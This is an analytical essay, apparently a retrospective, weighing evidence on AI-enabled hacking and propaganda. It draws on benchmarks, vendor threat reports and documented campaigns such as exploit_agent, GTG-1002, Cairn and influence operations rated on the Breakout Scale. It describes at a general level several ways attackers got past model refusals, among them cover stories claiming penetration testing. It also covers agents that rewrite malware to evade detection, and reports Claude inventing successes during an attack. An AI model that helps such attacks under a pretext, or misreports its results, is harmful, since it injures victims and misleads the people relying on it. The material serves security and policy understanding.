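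The agent does not have to find the flaw in this test, and even so the best model failed on more than four fifths of the tasks. The scores in the table also come from runs with standard defences switched off. Gary Marcus had complained about much the same thing when Anthropic announced Mythos. Wang and colleagues then tested the defences and found that they cut the success rate substantially, but not to zero. Marcus was therefore right that such tests exaggerate what a model could do to a well-defended machine, though this doesn't mean the defences are enough.

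The scores also don't show what ordinary customers could have done, because the researchers ran the main tests through special access programmes with the companies' safeguards disabled. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below the older Opus 4.6, but this may have little to do with skill, because it stopped after 14 minutes on average, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

Cost looks like a weaker obstacle than it did in the 2024 live test. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, including failures, or roughly $260 per working exploit. That would pay for about five hours of an expert's work at the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed.

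### A zero-day in criminal hands

On 11 May 2026, Google reported the first known zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described well-known criminal groups planning together to attack many systems at once. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web.

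Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. Its evidence was the script, which had long explanatory comments, a textbook style and an invented severity score. Such inferences can be wrong, and Google published no record of the criminals using a model. The flaw itself was real, and the vendor patched it after Google reported it.

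The exploit was less powerful than "zero-day" may suggest, because it required a valid username and password. It may also never have worked in practice, despite the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google thought its discovery might have prevented the attack, and the article added that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit had probably hindered them.

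The program ran as its developer had written it, but the developer had made a mistaken assumption about what to trust. Automated scanners would probably have missed this flaw, because they look mainly for crashes and dangerous handling of input. Google argues that language models are good at noticing such flaws because they can compare what code does with what it was evidently meant to do. If Google is right, this case is a better answer to Rohlf's point about existing tools than anything in the 2024 papers, although a careful human reviewer might also have found the flaw.

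Google also sells security services, and the same report promotes its AI products for finding and fixing flaws, so the company has a reason to describe attackers as formidable. That justifies some caution about phrases such as "industrial-scale", but less about the specific findings, several of which were about misuse of Google's own model.

State hackers had been using AI for similar work. Google saw APT45, a group linked to North Korea, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that the group could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI. This resembles the one-day study quite closely, except that people still decided what to do with the results.

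### The exploit_agent attacks

By November, Google was reporting attacks that did not need those people. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said in its title that attackers' use of AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". The report's main example was a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that used several AI agents to watch for security patches in widely used software. A patch shows what the vendor has changed, which hints at the flaw being fixed. When a patch appeared, the system worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it, without human involvement at any stage. Google believed this was the first attack of its kind.

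The hackers were less impressive than their software. *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l’IA trouver et exploiter* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Google found the tool on a server they had left unprotected. Their attacks were also noisy and left plenty of traces. Victim data on the server pointed to French websites, mostly in media, entertainment and education. Google named no group or government, but it believed the hackers spoke Russian, based on comments in the code.

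"Without a human in the loop" means here that people no longer had to study each patch, write each exploit and launch each attack. Somebody still built the system, paid for access to the models and set it running, and one of its files included instructions on where to enter the passwords for AI services. The claim is narrower than saying an AI decided to attack French broadcasters, but it is the one that matters for the 2024 research, in which Fang and colleagues demonstrated an agent that took a description of a known flaw and attacked the software by itself. Thirty-one months after their paper, Google had found criminals doing a more difficult version of this, starting from the patch.

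The time AI saves attackers could matter more than the skill it gives them. Many customers take days or weeks to install a patch, and that delay used to be fairly safe because exploits were slow to write. In a 2020 study by the security firm Mandiant, quoted by Anthropic, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched flaws. Anthropic then tried the same task with Claude Mythos Preview, which turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits by itself. Though below half, that success rate is quite good for attackers who don't need a particular target and will attack any site that turns out to be vulnerable.

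It is unclear how much damage exploit_agent did or how many sites it broke into. Otto's account mentions victims' data but doesn't name any victims or give figures for break-ins or losses.

### Two holes in PHP

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, released fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a server. This was a chance to see what happens when a serious flaw becomes public and many people have AI.

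AI helped defenders find the flaws. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the flaws first drew serious attention when AI companies reviewed PHP that summer. One of the flaws had already come up in a 2024 security audit. PHP's small team had argued about how to fix it and made no progress, partly because nobody knew of a way to use it to run code. On the day PHP released the fixes, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

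Hundreds of supposed exploits for the two flaws appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thought AI had probably written them. This is the best support in the 2026 record for people who expected AI to produce more noise than danger. Asking a model for an exploit is easy, and many people who posted the results evidently had not checked them. But the support is limited, because some of the exploits may have worked, and a single reliable one can spread quickly. Defenders also have to spend time finding out which ones are real.

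Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. It is unknown whether the attacker used AI, so the attempt can't count as a real-world counterpart to any of the demonstrations.

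The episode is mixed evidence for Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Defenders had a lead of about two months, but they used nearly all of it because a model can find a flaw in an afternoon, while the people responsible still have to agree on a repair that won't break websites.

### What the zero-day counts measure

Google counted 22 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from a monthly average of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. These figures appeared in an article about automated attacks, but they don't show whether AI caused the increase.

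The count records how many previously unknown flaws attackers used, regardless of who found them or how, so it doesn't measure AI's share. Working that out would require knowing how the attackers discovered each flaw and wrote each exploit. In the May case, Google had the criminals' script to examine, but defenders who see only the traces of an attack usually have much less evidence.

Google's count of zero-days would miss some of the most automated attacks. Exploit_agent started from patches, and a flaw is no longer a zero-day once the vendor has issued a patch. An attacker could use AI this way to break into thousands of companies that are slow to install patches, and Google's total would not rise. The total can also rise for reasons unrelated to attackers' use of AI. Defenders may have become better at spotting attacks, perhaps with AI of their own, and one well-equipped group that uses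 four new flaws in a single campaign adds four to the total.

If the flaws were independent of one another, chance would very rarely produce 22 when the average is 11, so something probably changed in August. AI plausibly contributed, and it would be odd if it hadn't, given the rise in test scores during 2026. But nobody has published the case-by-case evidence needed to estimate how much it contributed.

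### The Mythos warning

Claude Mythos Preview is the most recent of the disputed demonstrations, so there has been less time to see whether attackers will exploit software flaws in the way it suggested. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Critics called the announcement hype.

*ExploitGym* allows a rough check on that charge. Mythos produced about ten times as many working exploits as Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos overall and did better on the Linux kernel, so another company had a model nearly as good within weeks. Wang and colleagues worked with Anthropic to get the Mythos results, and their team included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academics designed the test, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both involved, so it is hard to see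 it as an advertisement for either company.

The research group Epoch AI reached a similar view in June 2026, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos' ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This is consistent with the security company Aisle reproducing some of Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper models. Anthropic's critics had a stronger case about finding flaws than about exploiting them.

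In September Anthropic stated that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos-class models. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the warning was exaggerated. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to organisations it chose, and the Mythos-class model it released to the public in June had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. One would expect no misuse if these precautions worked, but also if the danger had been small all along. Anthropic can also report only what it detects, and it can't see what people do with other companies' models or with models they run themselves, which exploit_agent used for part of its work.

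### Score

The criminals' zero-day and APT45's work on known flaws both belong at the third level of the outcome scale, "AI assisted people". Exploit_agent reaches the fourth level, "AI carried out steps itself". Its server held victims' data, so the top level, "documented harm", would also be reasonable, but I would want at least one confirmed break-in or loss before moving it up.

It is still uncertain whether AI has made this kind of attack more harmful overall. The tests give good evidence of added speed, and a shorter gap between patch and attack is bad for anyone who installs updates late. But the public cases from 2026 include an exploit that may never have worked, many broken PHP exploits, and a campaign of unknown size against French websites.

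Rohlf's verdict on GPT-4 has held up well, but as a forecast it was out of date after about two years. Rohlf also predicted that AI would help defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers. The PHP review shows that AI does help defenders, but nothing published so far comes close to showing an advantage of that size.

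## Did AI agents come to carry out whole intrusions?

Exploiting a flaw is only one stage of a break-in. An intruder who wants a company's data has to find a way in, get from the first machine to others, work out what is worth taking and copy it out. An agent that can do each of these may still not complete the whole sequence, because every step is another chance to fail. If an attack takes 32 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and a single failure ends the attempt, fewer than one attack in five succeeds.

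In 2025, researchers got AI agents to carry out whole intrusions on simulated company networks that nobody was defending. Real attackers were already giving agents much of the same work that summer, and in the autumn of 2026, agents in a single campaign broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies with very little human help. The obvious doubt about the simulations was that real networks would stop the agents. That may still be true of well-defended networks, but many companies don't have one.

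### The simulated networks

In June 2025, Anthropic described an experiment with Carnegie Mellon University in which language models attacked ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. With a toolkit called Incalmo, the models took over five of the networks completely and four partly. Without it, no model did more than extract a single file.

With Incalmo, the model chooses a task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software written by specialists runs the commands to carry it out. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (*Incalmo*, 2025) chose this design after studying how earlier systems failed. The models in those systems had wasted effort on irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong and lost track of what they were doing as the record of their work grew longer.

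In the full paper, Singer and colleagues compared Incalmo with the best earlier AI system on 40 networks. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network. The researchers counted how many of each network's important machines or data sets each system captured.

| Networks (of 40) where the system captured: | Incalmo | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one important item, in at least one attempt | 37 | 3 |
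| At least one important item, in all five attempts | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the important items | 21 | 0 |
| All of the important items | 9 | 0 |

Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

Singer and colleagues also made the comparison with existing tools that Rohlf had asked for. They ran Caldera, an established program that rehearses attacks without using a language model, on ten of the networks, and it made little progress.

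Much of Incalmo's advantage came from the specialists' software, though. When the researchers replaced the ready-made tasks with smaller, low-level actions, none of the ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. When they handed all of the specialists' work to AI agents, the system failed on all three networks tested. With the full toolkit, even small, cheap models succeeded on most networks. So the experiment showed that a language model could direct an intrusion if experts had already built reliable parts for it. Anthropic acknowledged that some of those parts were made with the test scenarios in mind and that an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks.

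Newer models needed less help. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) quoted an Anthropic post reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could now break into a minority of the test networks using only standard open-source tools. He wrote, "AI models are getting better at this faster than I expected."

The next jump came in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos was the first model to take over a simulated company network the institute had built. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute thought it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

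Agents also make more progress when they use more computing. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing used per attempt added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no point at which this stopped.

### Were the tests too easy?

Nobody was defending any of these networks. In a real company, an agent that tries hundreds of things may set off an alarm early on, and somebody may then shut it out. The institute's tests had no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Singer and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation, and added that companies publish so little about their networks that any simulation is partly guesswork.

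This is a good reason to doubt that the scores would carry over to a bank with a large security team, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would carry over to other organizations. One of the simulated networks imitated that of Equifax, the American credit bureau that lost sensitive customer data in 2017. Equifax was a large company with a lot to protect, yet its network was rather like the simulated one. The attackers got in through a flaw that had been public for two months, found passwords stored as plain text, and copied data from 48 databases.

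The objection also depends on the attacker caring which network they get into. A spy may need access to one ministry, but an extortionist can try many companies and demand money from those with weak security.

### The extortion case

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to steal data and demand money for it. The attacker, whom the company called GTG-2002, hit at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for people it catches abusing AI. According to The Japan Times (2025), the stolen material included medical and financial records, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

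Anthropic's Jacob Klein said at the time, in an interview quoted by OODA Loop, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the same case quite differently, stating that humans "remained very much in the loop" and that the attacker started from already compromised remote-access systems.

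Anthropic's August and November descriptions of the extortion case each suited the announcement they appeared in. In August the case was the news. In November Anthropic was presenting another attack as the first of its kind, which made the earlier one look more ordinary. The November description is more specific, so it is probably more accurate. If so, GTG-2002 was a person working with a very capable AI assistant, which did a lot of the work inside the victims' networks but had help getting in.

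Anthropic said it discovered this attacker in June 2025, the same month it published the Incalmo results. Criminals began using AI to help exploit software flaws about two years after the laboratory papers on it, but in this case there was hardly any delay between the research and the misuse.

### The espionage case

The November report was about GTG-1002, which Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed the group using Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

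The attackers had built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude explored the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines, and sorted the data it found by its likely value to a spy.

People chose the targets. They also had to approve the step from exploring a system to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the choice of what to take. These decisions were quick. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours in a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

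Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. It published no formula for the estimate. The examples are evidence that AI did a large share of the work measured in hours, but much weaker evidence that it supplied a large share of the skill. Someone had to design the software, pick the targets and recognise a worthwhile result, and ten minutes of an expert's judgement may be harder to replace than four hours of searching.

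Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Test scores can hide this weakness, since a laboratory knows whether its agent really captured the data and does not have to check the agent's claims as an attacker does.

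### Doubts about the November report

Several security specialists doubted some or all of Anthropic's account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders check their systems for the same intruder. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get the models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that experts disagreed mainly about how autonomous the operation had been.

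Beaumont's objection was the most serious, and nothing published since has resolved it for this case. Without published traces of the attack, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the number of victims and how the work was divided between the AI and its operators. Anthropic added more technical detail to its later reports, which is some evidence that the complaint was fair.

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, later recovered records of other attackers' work with coding agents. In answer to Tentler, the records showed that attackers met the same refusals as everybody else and kept trying. In one intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*, Claude refused to continue after recognising a live system whose owner had not clearly agreed to a test. The operator started again with a cover story, and Claude complied.

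Critics also pointed out that the group had used ordinary tools. Anthropic itself had reported that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers use every day. Defenders know these programs well, so the attacks should have been easier to spot than ones using new malware. But Anthropic argued that if a spy agency needed nothing special apart from software to connect Claude to common tools, less capable groups could soon copy the method, a prediction that events in 2026 confirmed.

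### What other investigators found

The strongest evidence against the charge of marketing came from investigators who don't sell language models, though most of them sell security services and so also have an interest in alarming people. These investigators usually got their evidence by finding an attacker's computer unprotected on the internet, as Google did with exploit_agent.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker's AI agent had exposed its own tools, settings and session logs by starting a file server in its home directory. The attacker mainly used an agent program called Hermes with the Chinese model DeepSeek.

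Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes what may well be the same campaign, and it offers the clearest support for people who expected real networks to defeat agents. The autonomous attacks stalled at the targets' login barriers. The attacker then used information the AI had gathered about the targets to break in by hand and steal data.

Another attacker got much further. Gambit's April 2026 report, summarised in VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, describes one person who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit recovered forensic material from the operation and concluded that the attacker used AI to explore systems, run commands, develop exploits and analyse data. The attacker took hundreds of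 millions of citizen records, more than Mexico's population, so many citizens must appear several times.

Attackers differ a great deal in how much they delegate. TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, examined three exposed servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) sets out the differences:

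- In the first case, a platform with 44 specialised agents ran the process from the first search to the written report. It tested weaknesses at 19 or more organisations.
- In the second, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan and write tools faster. This attacker stole land and business records from a server that still had its default password.
- In the third, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools and scripts.

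The most automated case was not clearly the most damaging. TrendAI's examples of stolen data come from the second case. Its figure for the first counts organisations that the platform tested, which is weaker evidence of damage than a count of break-ins.

Attackers gave their agents orders even when the attacks were highly automated. In an attack on Thailand's finance ministry, the operator supplied the goals and tools, and the agent did routine work without constant supervision, according to Searchlight Cyber's summary of an investigation by the security company Hunt.io. Hunt.io found no evidence that the files the agent had catalogued left the ministry.

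### Russian spies and data thieves

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the method it had described the previous November had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including two in which attackers used the same help very differently.

GTG-20006 is a Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic thinks is consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. It took mail from at least eight organisations. It also stole registry data on over half a million companies and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

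Spies have long had to replace their malware once security companies learn to recognise it, which takes time and money. This group did something new by giving that work to agents, which watched for detection, modified the malware when a security product flagged it and repeated the process until none did. The human operator stepped in mostly to improve the agents' instructions. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, "at least in theory". Detection that looks for suspicious behaviour should suffer less than detection that looks for known files.

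A report Microsoft had published in July 2026 partly supports Anthropic's account of the attacks. It covered one of the group's methods, which used hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach travellers' devices. The account of what AI did in the attacks still rests on Anthropic's own records.

The other case involves GTG-50014, a set of criminals who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also stole login credentials for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

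The attackers in these cases moved quickly. In one break-in, they went from first access to mass theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A defender who reviewed alerts the next morning would have been too late to stop either. The attackers also stole victims' access keys for AI services and used one at the victim's expense for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

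Some of the more alarming claims are unconfirmed. After breaking into an energy company, the criminals boasted that they could remotely control the charging of electric cars at customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as the criminals' claim.

These two cases are poor evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. If Anthropic's attribution is right, GTG-20006 belongs to one of the most capable espionage services in the world, and ShinyHunters was carrying out very large data thefts before agents could help. Both groups got faster and could handle more victims at once, but it is hard to say what they would have achieved without Claude. The attacker in Mexico is better evidence, since one person did what would normally take a team, though the public account includes little about that person's skill.

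### More than 1,200 websites

The largest automated campaign in the public record came to light in October 2026. After reading that criminals were using an open-source program called Cairn, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for control panels they had left open. Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) reports more than 20 panels that were probably malicious, 14 of which seemed to belong to one Chinese-language operation.

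Cairn gives a group of agents a starting point and a goal. The agents post each fact they find on a shared board, decide what to try next and continue until they reach the goal or have nothing left to try. A person can add hints. In this operation the goal was lasting access to online shops and payment systems, mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia. The choice of targets also looked largely automated, with software checking that each site was a real shop that accepted orders.

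Reuters saw the findings before publication and went through the hacker's records itself to identify victims Fagerland had not named. Its story, carried by Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), reports attempts on more than 1,200 sites and break-ins at more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker's instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long. The agents, which seemed to run on DeepSeek and Claude Code, typically took about 23 hours to complete a successful break-in.

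Fagerland put the cost at about $5,000, or $50 per success. That allows a comparison with the live test by Fang and colleagues in 2024:

| | GPT-4 agent, 2024 | Cairn campaign, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites tried | about 50 | more than 1,200 |
| Successes | 1 flaw found | more than 100 companies breached |
| Success rate | 2% | about 8% |
| AI cost per site | $4.19 | about $4.17 |
| AI cost per success | about $210 | about $50 |

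The cost of trying a site hardly changed, but the agents achieved much more for the money. The comparison is rough, since one success in 50 is a tiny sample and the two groups of sites differed. If anything, it understates the improvement, because the 2024 researchers picked sites that looked neglected and found only a flaw, while the Cairn agents got into the systems of large companies.

Fifty dollars is little to recover under Florêncio and Herley's test of whether an attack pays on average, although the figure leaves out the hacker's time and equipment. But some of these break-ins may have been worth nothing. SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Other attackers clearly profited from the method or came close. Fagerland watched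 another Cairn user steal a trove of credit card data, and Gambit had documented a similar spree in September that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 card records.

Breaching a website is also a smaller achievement than taking over a network of dozens of machines, as the laboratory agents did. Neither account shows how often the agents went further into a company. In at least one case, after finding no weakness in a big company's main application, they searched for related systems, found an exposed control panel and, after hours of trial and error, reported getting its server to run their commands. Fagerland, who has almost three decades of experience, was impressed. An agent's own report is imperfect evidence, since Claude had invented successes for GTG-1002, but companies did confirm break-ins, so it is unlikely that the agents made everything up.

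It isn't certain that one person ran the campaign. Reuters describes a single hacker, while Fagerland calls it an activity cluster and sometimes a group. If several people were involved, the campaign is somewhat weaker evidence of how much AI can help an individual.

### The Swiss cases

In November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed attacks by AI agents. Four of the five attacks succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers, and two of those three succeeded but caused no major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) attributes these figures to an official advisory on 24 November and a broadcast interview two days later with Florian Schütz, the agency's director.

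The numbers are small, but they come from a government agency, which has less to gain from frightening people than a company that sells AI or security services. The victims also came forward voluntarily. Four out of five is not a reliable success rate, because a company that finds an intruder has a reason to call the authorities, while one that blocked an attack may never know that an agent had tried. Schütz's agency has not said who was behind the attacks or how it established that agents carried them out.

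Italy's government incident response team also described agents breaking into many systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. It said the attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and systems with no login. TrendAI came to the same conclusion in Japan, describing the attackers' work as still "looking for unlocked doors".

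People who doubted that agents could beat a competent defender were partly right. Few of the public cases show agents overcoming strong defences by themselves, while many show agents finding weak ones. But it was wrong to infer from this doubt that real networks in general were safe.

### Malware that queries a model

Some malware calls a language model while it runs. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a program that queried an online model for the commands it needed to collect files from infected computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hacking group APT28. That November, Google described PromptFlux, an experimental program designed to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid detection, and judged that it could not yet compromise a victim's device. Another program, PromptLock, which security researchers first took for criminal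 ransomware, was a university prototype. LameHug shows that real attackers have tried this approach, but a programmer could have written its commands in advance, and defenders can try to block the connection to the AI service that such a program needs. Agents that direct an attack from outside the malware have done far more damage.

### Score

Attacks by agents reached the top of the outcome scale, "documented harm", by August 2025, when GTG-2002's victims had lost medical and financial records. The espionage case that autumn and the Mexican case also belong there. The Cairn campaign does too because its break-ins were confirmed, although the value of what the attackers got is unclear. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's models also broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but that breach does not count because no person had directed them at a victim.

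AI very probably made the harm worse, mainly by letting attackers try many more targets and move through them faster. The case that it turns beginners into capable intruders is weaker. According to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, Gambit's study of a gang that used the Cursor coding agent suggested instead that experienced criminals were using agents to get rid of slow manual work. The Cairn campaign, which used very short instructions and free software, is the best evidence so far that much less experience might be enough, but nobody has identified who wrote the instructions.

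## Were warnings about machine-written propaganda borne out?

Propagandists took up language models much as researchers had warned they would, but it is harder to say whether this has changed many people's minds. A stolen database is evidence that a hacker succeeded, but measuring the effect of a fake news article would require knowing who read it, whether they believed it and what they would have thought otherwise. For real propaganda campaigns, the public evidence rarely goes beyond who might have seen the material.

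### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was holding back the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as misleading news articles and fake social media posts. It published a much smaller model instead. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions while selected research institutions studied the full one. According to MIT Technology Review, the first public version was 8% of the full size and the second about a quarter.

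Some researchers thought the warnings about GPT-2 were hype. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Others compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had let people fake pictures for years. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended the company and replied that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

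OpenAI reported its first results that August. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. It knew of five other groups that had already reproduced the full model, and it released its own version in November.

The five copies suggest that withholding the model could have delayed access to similar models by only a few months. The lack of known misuse is weaker evidence for the sceptics, because the best version was not yet public and text that is very hard to detect could have been in use unnoticed. The credibility tests were also limited, because a reader can take an article for real news without changing their mind about anything.

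### GPT-3 and the troll farm

In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, paired the next model, GPT-3, with human operators and tested it on six disinformation tasks. The tasks ranged from writing tweets that denied climate change to persuading Americans to change their minds about sanctions on China, according to CSET's *Can AI Write Disinformation*. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* used the Russian effort to interfere in the 2016 American election, which had needed hundreds of people, as its point of comparison.

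The researchers did not expect GPT-3 to replace everyone in a disinformation operation, but they thought it could help people write "moderate- to high-quality messages" on a much greater scale than before, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021). Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted them as saying that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the 2016 campaign. Their forecast was mainly about how disinformation would be produced, and it has held up well.

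### What the propagandists did

In 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on covert influence operations that used its models. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation's material spreads. A score of 1 means the material stays within one community on one platform, and a 2 means it appears on several platforms without catching on among real users. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

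DCWeekly, a news site with ties to Russia, offered a better test of what AI added than view counts did, because it switched to AI partway through its life. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues compared its articles from before and after the switch. The site published more afterwards and covered a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The comparison can't rule out that the site also gained money or staff at about the same time. Still, the large increase in output with no obvious loss of quality is close to what CSET had predicted.

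By 2026 propagandists were using AI for far more than articles. Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September report and gave eight of them a Breakout rating:

| Who ran it | What they used Claude for | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan political operator | Batches of 50 tweets made to look like spontaneous opinion | 1 |
| A French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
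| A Turkish technology company | A system for targeting Malaysian voters and running about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| People tied to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating a real activist in live conversations | 2 |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in several languages | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
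| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony for the UN and files on its human rights experts | 3 |
| A Russian operative in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a local radio station | 4 |

The French agency's case shows that volume alone can achieve little. Its network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake accounts promoted the articles, but most of those Anthropic examined drew little visible response from real people.

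The Russian radio operation reached more people because it had a radio station. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded and funded the station in 2017, well before anyone there could use Claude. The ninth case, which Anthropic did not rate, was similar. People working for Russian state media used Claude as an editor. AI let one employee do more work, but the audience came from the broadcaster. The results Anthropic could trace ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast.

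In the radio case, Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, and it helped score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. The 2021 tests focused on writing messages, so they missed some of this office work, which may be more useful to a propagandist than additional tweets.

Anthropic often catches an operation while its operators are still building it, so low ratings for engagement may partly reflect early bans. It also chose its most notable cases, so typical ones probably reached even fewer people. It is also unclear whether the ghost-written testimony was delivered. Anthropic's summary of trends lists it as delivered at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but in describing the case Anthropic could not confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

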